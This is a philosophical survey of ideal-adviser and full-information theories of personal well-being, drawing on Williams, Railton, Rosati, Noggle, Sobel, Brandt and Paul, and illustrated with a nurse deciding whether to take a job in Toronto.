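Philip Pettit and Smith, in *External Reasons* (2006), treat the loose connection between advice and motivation as an advantage. They break Williams's account of internal reasons down into three independent conditions, two of which matter here. In Tubert's version, A has an internal reason to do X only if:

(a) A+ would want A to do X in A's circumstances, where A+'s desires conform to principles of reason; and

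(b) A actually has the capacity to recognise this fact and respond to it.

Smith (2004) also reads Williams as requiring such a capacity, and points out that this explains why cats don't have reasons of this kind. Pettit and Smith propose that condition (a) is enough for an account of reasons in general. Reasons that also meet (b) are internal, and those that meet only (a) are external, because the person has them but cannot see them. Owen Wingrave's family could then be right that he has a reason to join the army, if his fully rational self would want him to join.

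Tubert replies that Pettit and Smith can't consistently say this. They rejected the example model because the squash player's rational self has to allow for what he is incapable of doing. But if his inability to control his temper belongs to his circumstances, so does any inability to recognise or respond to a consideration. If A+ is inclined to advise A to do X, and then realises that A could never grasp the point of it, A+ has to change the advice, just as the squash player's rational self had to give up on the handshake. So whenever (a) holds, (b) holds too, and no external reasons are left. Tubert agrees with Williams that "I cannot" puts a stop to advice. For example, we wouldn't advise a friend who is late for work to open her wings and fly.

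This seems convincing for *advice*, but condition (a) is about what A+ *wants*, and people often want others to do things even when those others can't see why they should. The man who thinks he is James Bond can't grasp that he is ill, but he can walk into a hospital. His informed self would surely be glad if he did, even if he went to look for an enemy agent. So being unable to see the point of doing something is different from being unable to do it, and only the second is like the squash player's problem.

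Tubert tries to close this gap by restricting the relevant desires to those that A+ would express in sincere advice. She uses the restriction against Eric Wiland's example of a therapist who tells a couple to abstain from sex in the hope that they will have more of it. She says this is treatment, not advice, because the therapist is manipulating the couple instead of addressing them as rational people. This is a reasonable view of advice, but it means that external reasons are ruled out largely by the restriction, not by including A's capacities in the circumstances. Pettit and Smith could simply reject the restriction.

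I think a theory of personal good has no obvious use for the restriction.

Sušnik accepts that the man has no reason to see a psychiatrist if he has no way of finding out that he isn't James Bond. That may be true, but seeing one would still be very good for him.

### Which of A's traits should the adviser respect?

In 1963, R. M. Hare asked whether imagining myself in your position includes imagining that I have your likes and dislikes. Every self-advice account has to answer this question.

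A+, A's informed self, must take some of A's desires into account. In Tubert's examples, Jane enjoys Russian novels and so may have a reason to read *War and Peace* over the summer, while Mike, who dislikes novels, may have none. If A+ ignored such differences, it would recommend the same books to everyone. But A+ can't defer to all of A's desires either, or it would have to recommend the petrol. A self-advice theorist therefore has to say which of A's traits A+ should respect as circumstances and which it should correct as errors.

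An adviser can take a desire into account by planning around it, by counting its satisfaction as a point in favour of an option, or both. The squash player's adviser has to plan around his desire to hit his opponent, as it would plan around a sprained ankle, but it doesn't follow that the adviser should count satisfying that desire in favour of anything. With Jane's liking for Russian novels, the adviser should do both.

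Tubert draws the line with a distinction that Thomas Nagel had used for another purpose. A *motivated* desire depends on other desires through reasoning. I want to take the number 5 because I want to go to the beach and believe that the bus goes there. An *unmotivated* desire has no such basis, as when I wake up simply wanting to be at the beach. We can criticise a motivated desire if the desire behind it has gone, or if it rests on a false belief or a mistake about means and ends. Tubert argues that we can't criticise unmotivated desires in this way because they don't depend on other desires. The adviser therefore holds them constant. Her full proposal is:

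**A has a reason to do X in circumstances C if and only if A+, who deliberates soundly, would advise A to do X in C, where C includes A's abilities and A's unmotivated desires.**

The rule works well for a simple craving. Irina longs for pickles and John doesn't. Her craving isn't based on any further aim, so her adviser respects it, and she has a reason John lacks to eat some. Lonnie wants milk for two reasons. He mistakenly thinks it will settle his stomach, and his adviser can disregard that part of his desire. He also just craves something familiar. The adviser has to respect that craving, but can still recommend clear liquids because Lonnie wants much more to feel well.

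The squash player's urge to hit his opponent with his racket causes more difficulty. Smith calls it wholly the product of anger and frustration, and thinks we can leave it out when we imagine the player as rational. But the player didn't arrive at the urge by reasoning from something else he wanted, so on Tubert's rule it looks unmotivated. If we say instead that he wants to hit his opponent for revenge, the desire for revenge looks unmotivated. Either way, his adviser must hold a violent desire constant, and that desire seems to give him at least a weak reason to hit his opponent. Tubert can say that the player's other desires outweigh this reason, but many people would find it hard to accept that he has even a weak one.

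An addiction raises the same problem, and it can last for years. Suppose a smoker craves cigarettes and wishes he didn't. The craving isn't derived from any other desire, so his adviser has to respect it. This is partly sensible, because an adviser who ignored the craving might tell him to stop overnight when he could only manage to cut down. But on Tubert's rule the craving is also something to be satisfied, just like his wish to be free of it. Lewis could discount the craving because the smoker doesn't desire to have it, and Railton could ask whether the informed self would want him to want cigarettes. Tubert's rule specifies which desires the adviser must consider, but not how much each should count.

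It can also be unclear which kind of desire an addiction is. Perhaps the smoker started at sixteen to impress his friends and has long since stopped caring about that. Tubert says that a motivated desire can linger after the desire behind it has gone, and that it then gives no reason. But the craving no longer depends on anything else he wants, which is how she defines an unmotivated desire. His adviser may therefore dismiss the craving if we classify it by how it began, but must respect it if we classify it by what it depends on now.

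The rule seems best suited to desires based on false beliefs. The man with the glass of petrol wants to drink from it because he wants a gin and tonic and thinks the glass contains one. His adviser drops the desire for the glass but keeps the desire for gin, so the man has a reason to go to the shop and buy some.

But unmotivated desires can depend on false beliefs too. Tubert's own example is somebody who wants a round square for its own sake, because he believes there could be one. His adviser has to hold the desire constant, but is unlikely to recommend acting on it, since nothing could satisfy it. This reply doesn't cover desires we *can* satisfy. Sobel's woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart may want him for his own sake, with a false idea of what living with him would be like. If her desire is unmotivated, her adviser must respect it, even though better information would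 destroy it. We might insist that she really wants a happy marriage, but this won't be true of everyone in her position.

This is a serious problem, because cases like hers were a large part of the reason for consulting an informed self. Williams allowed that someone might imagine an outcome properly for the first time and find that he no longer wanted it. Tubert's adviser can see that the woman would lose her desire in this way, but must still treat it as fixed. Yet if we let information change unmotivated desires as well, we need another way to protect Irina's pickles and Jane's novels from an informed self whose tastes have changed. We can't say that the adviser should correct whichever desires are bad for A, since a theory of personal good was supposed to explain what is good or bad for A.

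### Why must the adviser be the same person?

On the example model, it is fairly clear why A+ has to be A, since the model concerns what A would do if A were better informed, not what somebody else would do. On the self-advice model, A+ forms a desire about the conduct of another person, or at least of someone in a very different position, and anybody can have a desire like that.

Nicholas Southwood's moral theory, which Suikkanen discusses, holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code we would agree to live by if we were perfectly rational in deliberating together. This theory also faces the conditional fallacy, because perfectly rational people would never settle disputes by coercion and so might not bother to forbid it. Southwood considered letting our rational selves agree on a code for us instead, but he rejected the idea as incoherent because people can agree only on how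 they themselves will live. People can, however, want things for others, as when I want my neighbour to see a doctor. The self-advice model depends on this ability to want things for others, so it allows that a neighbour could also be the judge.

Sušnik asks why, if what matters is that the adviser has the facts and reasons well, I should turn to my ideal self rather than to anyone else who is ideally placed. He also doubts that the resulting reasons are internal at all if the adviser could be a neutral observer. Smith, at least in 1995, had less need to worry about this, because he thought fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things. For those who don't expect such agreement, it matters a great deal who gives the advice.

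The best answer seems to be that A+ shares A's psychology and a stranger doesn't. But on Tubert's account, the parts of A's psychology that matter are already in the circumstances. Her formula puts Inês's unmotivated desires and abilities there, and A+ contributes only information and sound reasoning. If a counsellor had the same facts about Inês, was equally well informed, reasoned equally well, and advised her strictly on that basis, it is hard to see why his advice would differ. The reasons would still be internal in Tubert's sense, since they would depend on what Inês wants and can do.

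A counsellor might bring in aims of his own, such as wanting more nurses in Toronto. That is a good reason to require an adviser to be loyal to Inês's aims, but an outsider could meet this requirement, and the bored filmgoer's informed self did not.

It may still matter whether the adviser is one's own informed self. Suppose that Inês wants adventure and wants to be near her father, that neither desire is based on anything further, and that nothing about the two desires settles which should count for more. Two advisers who reasoned perfectly could then weigh them differently. A natural reason to give her informed self the last word is that it would weigh them as she would, but this is true only if she would still recognise its way of weighing them as her own after it had learned everything there is to know.

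## Would a fully informed self still speak for the person?

Inês's informed self knows what a night shift in Toronto is like in February. If it has full information, it also knows what it would be like for her to have become a nun, to have married at nineteen or to have stopped speaking to her father. Nobody could take all this in and still be much like the tired nurse who is considering a job offer. If her informed self would seem like a stranger to Inês, it is hard to see why she should defer to it rather than to the counsellor, who is also a stranger but has met many emigrant nurses.

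The informed self's main advantage was that its preferences start from the person's own, and several critics argue that full information destroys this advantage.

### Rosati's argument

Rosati starts from the resonance requirement and turns it against the theories that it seemed to support. Applied to Inês, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Something is good for Inês only if it connects with what she cares about. So if her informed self's preferences determine her good, the news that it wants something for her must have some pull on her.
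2. To understand her options fully, the informed self has to grasp them with its imagination and feelings, and for this it may need emotional capacities that she lacks.
3. People care about things through capacities of this kind, so the informed self may care about things that she doesn't.
4. She may therefore learn what it wants for her and remain unmoved. She can say that this fully informed person isn't really her.
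5. So its preferences don't determine what is good for her.

Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, explains the second premise with a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her informed self can't grasp how much this hurts them unless it empathizes with them, and once it does, it will probably want her to stop. But if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what it wants. Likewise, a woman who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would like her to.

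The pie analogy isn't quite fair, because the chocolate lover merely has a different taste, whereas the empathetic self has noticed that the friends are hurt. Even a woman without empathy might want to know this, if only to keep her friends. Norlin says it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their informed selves wanted for them, and he leaves it open. Probably most people would care if the informed self had found out something they had missed, and far fewer if it had only acquired new tastes.

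One could also reject the first premise. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for the resonance requirement and concludes that none of them succeeds. If he is right, her objection fails. But this does little to help anyone who wants the informed self to be the judge, because the resonance requirement was the main reason for preferring that self to an outside adviser.

Rosati isn't sure how strong her argument is. According to Shemmer, Rosati doesn't think the informed self has to be the same person, in the ordinary sense, as the actual one. Its reactions can have authority for us as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for a better one. Inês wanted to consult her informed self because she was tired and flattered and knew nothing about Canadian winters. If her informed self is free of these defects, she has a good reason to listen to it, however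 odd it is in other ways.

On this reply, the informed self has authority because the actual person endorses the improvements that produced it. That seems a good answer to the complaint "it isn't really me", but it limits how far we can idealise. Inês would be glad to know more about winters, but probably not to become someone who had lived so many lives that her father's illness seemed a small matter. Rosati also warns that becoming fully informed would change a person so much that she might pick up some repugnant traits.

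People may also endorse an idealisation only because they expect it to agree with them. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, points out that to hold a value is to think that it really is valuable, so someone with a deep commitment will rarely believe that an ideal judge would reject it. Inês might agree to be bound by her informed self while assuming that it would still put her father first. If she is wrong, it isn't obvious that her consent means much.

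Besides, she could give somebody else the same endorsement. A counsellor who is rested, has no reason to be flattered and has lived through twenty winters in Toronto also addresses the concerns that made her look for advice.

### What sort of person to become

Another of Rosati's reasons for doubting the informed self's authority is that people's ideals about what sort of person to be can conflict with their current motives. Suppose Inês is timid and would like to be bold. According to Rosati, full-information accounts can't deal properly with such cases, because they identify a person with her current motives, and Inês's ideal is to have different ones.

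Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a 1997 master's thesis, replies that ideals are among a person's motives. Inês wants to be bold just as she wants to stay near familiar streets, so her informed self can start from both. This seems right, and the theory needs almost no change to accommodate it, since Lewis's desires to desire are also part of a person's psychology. But the reply leaves open how much an ideal should count. If Inês has a hundred timid preferences and one faint wish to be bolder, an informed self that only added up her motives would advise her to stay at home. She might reasonably feel that her ideal should also help decide how much the timid preferences matter.

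Beaulieu also argues that we needn't worry if full information alters a person's motives, because the changes are beneficial. This is easy to accept when someone finds out that his glass contains petrol. It is much less clear when an informed Inês has stopped caring about nursing. If the change is beneficial by the standard of her personal good, the argument is circular, because personal good is what the theory was meant to define. We can't rely on the informed self's judgment either, since it might approve of the change even if what it learned had corrupted it. We could ask whether Inês, as she is now, would welcome the change. That is a sensible test, but it is the same as the endorsement reply, and some changes that full information could bring would fail it.

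### Loeb's dilemma

Correcting people's motives can conflict with keeping those motives their own. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, starts with cases where the two don't conflict. Someone wants to see a man hanged, then learns that the man is the defence lawyer and not the accused. A philosopher is thinking of giving up his career to become a lifeguard, then learns that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In both cases the new desire is clearly an improvement. It also still belongs to the same person, since the philosopher, for example, presumably wanted a decent income all along.

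Loeb argues that no single theory can accommodate both the epistemic intuition and the tie between a person's good and her motives. If we inform the person only slightly, her desires remain her own, but some may still depend on ignorance. If we remove all relevant ignorance, the desires may no longer have much to do with her.

Noggle uses a series of small steps to show why it is difficult to find a stopping point in between. Cathy doesn't want a cat, but only because she wrongly believes that she is allergic to cats. Dave is lonely and would love to have a cat, but the idea has never occurred to him. Someone else believes his friends when they tell him that opera would enrich his life, but he won't actually want to go until he has heard some, and perhaps not until he has had some musical training. Another person is too impatient to enjoy being a parent, but could become more patient and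 find it immensely rewarding. If we corrected Cathy's belief and left the impatience alone, we would need to explain why.

But once we start to correct character, we need to know which traits are the right ones. Noggle says he might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, or leave philosophy for business school if he became more worldly. We can't check a personality against the facts, as we can a belief, unless we already know which kind of life is good for him. To avoid begging the question, his informed self would have to consider his options from the standpoint of every person he could become, including a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi. He doubts that enough of him would be left for him to care what such a judge preferred, and he quotes Mark Johnston, who thinks one could hear the judge's verdict and reply, "without showing any contempt for reason or value, 'So what?'" Noggle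 calls this judge an "ideal observer", but unlike Firth's impartial observer, it is an improved version of the person himself.

Noggle thinks that appealing to what people actually want, rather than what they would want if they knew more, only hides the difficulty. Dave wants company, and a cat would give him company, but strictly speaking he doesn't want a cat. So we have to count a desire as satisfied by anything that amounts to getting what the person wants. But suppose someone would like a minor political career, and he would have one if he converted to extreme racism and rose through the Ku Klux Klan. To avoid saying that this would make his life go better, we have to say which conversions are improvements, and the appeal to actual desires was meant to avoid that question.

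### Leaving the core alone

Noggle thinks the mistake is to treat desires like beliefs. A judge of truth can safely lose whatever is peculiar to one person's point of view, because what is true for one person is true for everyone. But what makes you well off may not make me well off, so a judge of my good has to keep some of my peculiarities.

Noggle therefore proposes to limit which parts of a person we idealise. He pictures a person's psychology as a web. At its core are the values, projects and convictions she has built the rest around, together with some basic desires that probably everyone has, such as those for love and self-esteem. At the edges are passing whims and desires for particular things. Noggle would correct the edges and leave the core intact, so that her other desires serve her central ones better. For Inês, the core might include her loyalty to her father and her wish to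 be a good nurse, while her picture of Toronto is near the edge. Her informed self can replace that picture with a true one and still be recognisably her.

This rule handles some cases that caused trouble for Tubert, whose adviser had to respect any desire that wasn't based on a further desire. Noggle's adviser can ask how much of the person's life is built on the desire. For the woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, the desire for love is probably more central than the desire for this particular man, so her informed self can give up the longing when it learns what the marriage would be like. Similarly, a smoker is unlikely to have built his life around his craving.

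The rule avoids Loeb's dilemma only by giving up part of the epistemic intuition, because people can also be wrong about what is most important to them. Suppose Inês has organised her life around her father because she believes he gave up a career to raise her, but he didn't. If her loyalty is at the core, the rule requires her informed self to keep it, even though an ordinary fact that a relative could have told her might destroy it. It seems strange to say that this fact has no bearing on what is good for her.

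Noggle also has to put some familiar questions outside the theory. He says that asking what would make someone's life go well is like asking what move to make in a game of chess, while asking what sort of person to become is like asking whether to play chess or draughts. The second question calls for moral ideals, or ideals of a life worth admiring, and not just an account of personal good. He considers Rosati's example of a man, whom Noggle names Randy, who has memorised Ayn Rand's *The Virtue of Selfishness* and lives by it. Randy is puzzled that other people think him rude and dogmatic, and he would very much like to have friends.

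Noggle says that Randy has two central values that don't fit together, and that Randy has to decide which to keep by seeing how best to fit most of his commitments into a coherent whole. On this view, Randy would not necessarily be better off without his creed. This is reasonable as long as Randy misses having friends. If he didn't, Noggle could still appeal to the desire for love, which Noggle thinks everyone probably has, but this would bring his theory close to a list of things that are good for everybody.

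There is also no sharp line between the core and the edges, as he admits. This doesn't matter much for whether Cathy should get a cat, but it matters more when someone is thinking of emigrating, changing her religion or having a child. These are the decisions on which people would most like to consult an informed self.

Norlin suggests a different limit. He points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to a judge who knows everything about a person's options. Rosati might accept the account if the judge knew only what the person was capable of knowing. Her own statement of the resonance requirement appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free from emotional distress and aware of the available information. But limiting what a person learns doesn't necessarily limit how much it changes her. Inês could learn the name of every street in Toronto and remain the same person,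 while one sentence from her aunt might alter her completely.

### Better off dead

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raises the more alarming possibility that the informed self would conclude that Inês would be better off dead. It has intellectual powers that no actual person has and knows firsthand what the best lives are like, whereas her knowledge is patchy and her imagination limited.

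crazy88 and a co-author explain the objection by comparing this with how we might regard our own lives after an accident that caused severe brain damage. We might be unable to judge such a life fairly, because we would keep comparing it with the life we had before. They add that the problem isn't just that the informed self might recommend death, since death is sometimes the best thing for someone. The problem is that it might do so because Inês's life is much worse than its own, and a life can be much worse than another and still be well worth living.

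Murphy (1999) quotes a remark that suggests a deeper reason for the trouble. Sobel says the limitations we remove when we idealise someone play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. For example, Inês might love finding her way around an unfamiliar city. A judge who already knows every street can't enjoy this as she would, and might see only a series of wrong turns.

The objection is weaker when we only want to compare ordinary lives. A concert pianist may find two beginners equally painful to listen to and still know which of them plays better. Similarly, an informed self that looked down equally on life in Lisbon and life in Toronto could still rank them correctly. But it might instead favor whichever life was closer to its own, perhaps the one with more study in it, and this need not be the one that suits Inês. And some decisions, such as whether to refuse life-sustaining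 treatment, depend on whether a life is worth living at all.

Under this theory, we can't tell the informed self to ignore the contrast and consider only how good Inês's life is for her, because the theory defines how good her life is for her in terms of the informed self's preferences. crazy88 and the co-author consider replacing the single judge with a parliament of differently informed versions of the person, who vote and bargain. They admit that it is unclear how this would help, and all the members might look down on Inês.

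A limit on how far the informed self may change does better here. If the informed self keeps Inês's central values and something like her own powers of mind, it is not so far superior to her that it would look down on her. It can no longer know everything about her options, but this loss seems acceptable because most of what it would have known was irrelevant to her choice.

### Why would it wish her well?

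The informed self might also not care what happens to Inês. Shemmer imagines John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John wants this for his own sake, so we can't infer from it what would be good for the neighbour. The informed self and the actual person can also have different goals. If the informed self wanted leisure for itself and hard work for Inês, we would infer that it had a perverse wish to see her suffer, not that hard work was good for her.

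We also cannot assume that people feel kindly towards other versions of themselves. Noggle says he would feel disgust at the neo-Nazi he might have become, and the neo-Nazi would no doubt feel disgust at him.

Railton's theory has some protection against this, because he asks what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were to step into Lonnie's place. Someone who is about to become Lonnie has a selfish interest in Lonnie's comfort, so he doesn't need to be kind. But this makes Sobel's objection worse. An informed self that expects to turn into Inês is like a person who has just learned that he is about to suffer brain damage. He cares very much about what will happen to him, and that may be why he would rather die.

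The simplest remedy is to stipulate that the informed self is benevolent. As Shemmer points out, this makes the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at her well-being, which is what the theory was trying to define. A less obvious proposal is that the informed self should want the actual person to have whatever it wants for itself, except things she won't enjoy. For example, an informed self that has learned to appreciate fine wine might not want her to buy any, because with her untrained palate she wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. Shemmer thinks this proposal is circular too, because it relies on ideas of pleasure and well-being that the theory was meant to explain.

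Shemmer therefore requires that the advice be justifiable to the actual person. That person doesn't have to follow the justification, but there must be someone they could reasonably trust who would see why they should accept the advice. Imagine that Inês's informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and now wants her to convert too. If converting would be unreasonable from her point of view, even once she knew that her informed self wanted it, the wish doesn't count. So the test excludes at least some of the informed self's private enthusiasms without relying on claims about her well-being. But Shemmer argues that even the best version of Railton's account, which includes this requirement, fails to match our ordinary idea of what is good for a person.

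The circularity is a problem only if we are trying to define personal good. If we already have a rough idea of what it is for Inês's life to go well and only want advice about Toronto, we can look for a judge who is both well informed and fond of her. Her informed self may not be the best candidate, though, because we would have to stipulate its goodwill, while her friends have shown theirs.

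## How much should the judge know?

Most of the problems with Inês's informed self come from requiring it to know everything. We could require it to know less, but any fact we let it miss might matter.

The least demanding standard is *available information*, which is what Inês knows tonight plus what she could learn from some reading and a few phone calls. She could nearly meet this standard herself by the weekend, and she would hardly have changed by then. But if the Toronto hospital secretly plans to close her ward, a judge with only the available information will still recommend the job.

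We could instead give the judge only *decisive information*, meaning whatever facts would change the decision. The judge would then hear about the ward but not the name of every street. This should give most of the accuracy of full information without overloading the judge's mind. But Inês can't pick out the decisive facts without first learning many others.

If the judge has *full information*, no overlooked fact can undermine the verdict. But full information also makes the judge least like Inês, and as Rosati points out, it may give us a standard we can't use when we have to choose.

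Political philosophers face a similar trade-off when they ask which laws citizens would accept if they were better informed. In *Moderate Idealization*, Vallier distinguishes a full information standard from a weaker, "adequate" one. The case for the full standard is that it reduces errors, but the further the judge's considerations get from the citizens' own reasons, the less plausible it is to attribute them to the citizens.

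Loughran, in *Three Rival Versions of Nonmoral Goodness*, suggests keeping the judge close to the person by giving the judge exactly the information that the person herself would deem relevant. Someone will naturally care what she would choose if she were fully aware of that information. The proposal is attractive, but people can misjudge what is relevant. Tiberius (2005), in *Wisdom and Perspective*, mentions a reserved businessman in Ann Patchett's novel *Bel Canto* who discovers romantic love while terrorists are holding him hostage. Until then he didn't know that he was missing anything, so he would hardly have deemed information about romantic love relevant.

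### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) develops the most detailed of the theories that appeal to available information. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, and proposes using "good" for what a person would rationally desire.

The person, without a therapist, repeatedly confronts a desire with all the relevant, available information, "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". The available information consists of the science of the person's day, claims supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. Information is relevant if thinking about it would strengthen or weaken the desire.

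Brandt requires repetition because he thinks we acquire many desires and aversions by conditioning. A child who has met one vicious dog may fear all dogs, and hearing once that most dogs are friendly won't cure him. The timing matters because a drinker who remembers his hangovers only in the morning isn't thinking of them when he wants a drink.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of a book on rationality, describes a man of twenty who badly wants to start smoking. He knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far away to worry him. On Brandt's theory, he should picture himself at sixty, in detail, whenever he wants a cigarette. His desire is irrational if it would fade after enough repetitions, and rational otherwise.

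Brandt's procedure uses no value judgements. Nobody praises the smoker for giving up or tells him that health is worth having, and Brandt calls the process "value-free reflection". Brandt therefore comes closer than Harsanyi to the purely descriptive idealisation that Lewis wanted. His judge is also much less remote than Railton's, and Rosati doesn't regard his theory as quite a full-information account.

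Loeb objects that if we restrict information to the science of the day, what is good for a person will depend implausibly on when she lives. In 1900, nobody had established that smoking causes lung cancer, so a smoker might still have wanted to smoke however long he reflected on the available facts. We can reasonably call his desire rational, but smoking was still bad for him. Available information therefore seems a better standard for judging whether people chose sensibly than for defining what is good for them.

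A desire can also survive for bad reasons. If no amount of reflection on germs would weaken a man's compulsion to wash his hands, the compulsion is rational on Brandt's definition. Brandt insists that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure "would actually diminish it". *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, which contains the smoking example, objects that what *would* happen under therapy is as hypothetical as what conceivably might. This objection seems weak, since we can conceive of a vase bouncing off a stone floor and still know that it would break. But Brandt does make a person's good depend on which of his desires happen to survive therapy.

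Conversely, harmless desires may not survive vivid awareness of the facts. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard suggests that if he vividly realised what was going on inside his companions' bodies at dinner, he might no longer be able to eat in company. The facts about digestion are available and, on Brandt's definition, relevant, but it would be odd to conclude that dining with friends isn't good for him.

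### Velleman and the choice of pictures

Gibbard's example suggests that vividness may distort judgement. *Beyond the Obvious*, a study of how people process vivid information, reports that earlier experiments found such information carries disproportionate weight in people's judgements. Psychologists disagree about how robust the effect is, and a 1982 review by Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson found little support for it. But if the effect is real, Brandt's procedure could replace one distortion with another.

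Velleman (1988) points out that the same facts can be represented in many ways, which can have different effects on what someone wants. So there may be no single thing that a person would want if she were exposed to "the facts". This problem remains even if the procedure makes *every* fact vivid so that none gets an unfair advantage.

Inês could learn about the cold in Toronto from a table of January temperatures, a photograph of a frozen bus stop at five in the morning, a photograph of children skating in the sun, or the diary of a homesick nurse. All four could be accurate, and both photographs are vivid, but the bus stop might put her off Toronto while the skaters might make her long to go.

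Better reasoning can remove some effects of this kind. Since the 1980s, psychologists have found that people are more willing to accept a treatment if they hear that 80% of patients survive than if they hear that 20% die. The two statistics are equivalent, so Brandt could count the difference in willingness as a failure of logic. But no rule of logic specifies how much a photograph should move Inês.

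We could show her every possible representation, but then the order and number of repetitions might matter, such as whether she sees the bus stop last or a hundred times. We could also choose whichever representation produced the right desires, but Brandt's theory was supposed to determine which desires those are. The most natural answer is that she should learn what Toronto is like by living there, since all the pictures are meant to represent life there. But this answer abandons the available-information standard. It also assumes that living there has one effect on her, while Tubert's and Loughran's discussions suggest that the effect depends on what she is like when she arrives.

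### Two jobs and a half-informed judge

If full information is out of reach, getting as near to it as we can is sometimes a mistake. The following example, in which the facts and numbers are invented, shows why.

Suppose Inês has offers from two hospitals. Based on what she knows now, job A scores 6 and job B scores 5. She then learns that B includes a paid sabbatical, which adds 2 to B's score. Finally, she learns that the colleagues who make B pleasant are about to leave, which subtracts 3. B's score goes from 5 to 7 to 4, while A's stays at 6.

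| What the judge knows | Job A | Job B | The judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 6 | 5 | A |
| The sabbatical only | 6 | 7 | B |
| The departures only | 6 | 2 | A |
| Both facts | 6 | 4 | A |

The ignorant judge and the fully informed judge agree, but the judge who knows only about the sabbatical is wrong. So knowing more doesn't always make a judge better, unless the judge knows everything relevant to the choice.

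The example also makes decisive information harder to define. If we test each fact separately against what Inês knows now, only the sabbatical would change her decision. A judge who learned only that fact would choose B. We therefore have to test facts in combination. Brandt avoids this problem because he counts a fact as relevant if it would alter the *desire*, and the departures lower her desire for B from 5 to 2 even though they don't change her decision.

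A better definition would require enough information that nothing further could reverse the verdict. Knowing only about the departures would be enough, since the sabbatical would only raise B from 2 to 4. But Inês could be sure of this only if she knew that all the remaining facts together could not add more than 4. She can sometimes estimate such a limit, for example if she knows that no perk a hospital offers would matter that much to her.

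Inês's case is compatible with standard economic analysis. As Wang explains in a paper on why people avoid information, that analysis implies that information should never harm someone who is deciding alone, because it may help her and she can ignore it without being worse off. This claim concerns what she can expect before she knows what she will learn. Over many choices, nurses who ask about sabbaticals will do better on average than those who don't, even though asking misleads Inês this time. That average is enough for practical advice, but it doesn't help a theorist who *defines* Inês's good by the preferences of a half-informed judge, because the definition would imply that job B really is better for her.

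How much the judge should know is also a different question from how much it should tell her. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Psychological Persuasion*, argue that it is not always clear that a well-intentioned adviser should tell the whole truth when the listener's state of mind directly affects her well-being. If a list of everything that could go wrong in Toronto would only fill Inês with dread, her adviser could take the list into account without reading it to her.

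### Could anyone know what every life is like?

The scores in the two-jobs example are the same whichever fact Inês learns first. The order is more likely to matter when she has to learn what a whole life would be like.

Sobel, who concludes that the full-information approach is unworkable, considers how the judge could get this knowledge. It could hear reports of the lives open to Inês, but if some experiences can't be conveyed in words, reports are not enough. It could instead live the lives one after another, but then its memories of earlier lives would affect its experience of later ones. Suppose one possible Inês is a nun in a small village who has never wondered what else she might have done. A judge that remembers being a surgeon in Toronto could follow her routine, but it couldn't find out what that life is like for someone who has never thought of leaving.

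Sobel therefore considers an *amnesia model*. The judge lives one life and then forgets it completely, so that memories of it don't affect how the judge experiences the next. After the last life, all the memories return and the judge ranks the lives.

His first objection is that the judge's opinions may differ from one stage to another. It may think the nun's life narrow while it lives as a surgeon, then find the surgeon's life vain once it is a nun. When the memories return, the judge has to compare the two lives from some point of view, and we have no reason to think it will end up with the right one. His second objection is that the process might drive the judge mad, because a human mind may not be able to take in thousands of lives at once.

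Other philosophers give further reasons to doubt that anyone could have all this knowledge at once. Loughran suggests that someone who knows what it is like to feel deep compassion could not also be fully and vividly aware of what it is like to delight in other people's suffering. Tiberius argues that we can learn some of what is valuable only by being absorbed in it, and we can't be absorbed in everything at once. A rock climber who composed a shopping list and reflected on the meaning of life while climbing would miss much of what climbing has to offer. So greater powers of mind wouldn't remove this limitation, because part of what we want to know is what undivided attention is like.

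Shemmer accepts a version of this argument. He says that to decide which way of experiencing an event is best, the judge would have to occupy conflicting points of view simultaneously, which nobody can do. But the comparison may not have to be simultaneous. Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let the judge appreciate viewpoints it no longer holds. A woman of forty can remember how thrilling she found city life at twenty and take this into account, even if she now prefers the countryside. But she can't learn from memory how much the old thrill should count against her present contentment.

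We could also ask less of the judge. We compare two holidays without being able to relive either, and we don't expect the comparison to be exact. If the judge prefers Toronto at some stages and Lisbon at others, perhaps neither is better for Inês. This is a good reply when the options are close, but it would be disappointing if most important decisions turned out this way.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes a parliament whose members each develop along a different path, so no single mind has to contain every life. No member needs amnesia, and each is under less strain. But each member is only partly informed, and deciding how many votes the nun and the surgeon should have is much the same problem as deciding how one judge should weigh its memories of being each of them.

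### Transformative experience

Actual people face a version of the problem that the imaginary judge faces in the amnesia model. L. A. Paul discusses it in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she couldn't have learned this without it. It is *personally* transformative if it changes what she most cares about. Having a child can be transformative in both ways.

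Paul asks you to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have become vampires are delighted, but they say a human can't understand what it's like. On the usual theory of rational choice, you should assign a value to each outcome and weigh it by its probability. But if the value of being a vampire depends on what it would be like for you, and you can't know this beforehand, you have no value to assign. Paul thinks many people are in this position when they decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like.

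Elizabeth Harman replies that someone who has never had a child can learn whether she has good reason to have one from other people's testimony and from what she knows about herself. Paul worries that if you simply follow the evidence about other people, you leave your own point of view out of a decision that ought to be yours. She suggests that you instead decide whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. That is a sensible question, but someone who badly wanted to discover what parenthood was like could still be miserable as a parent.

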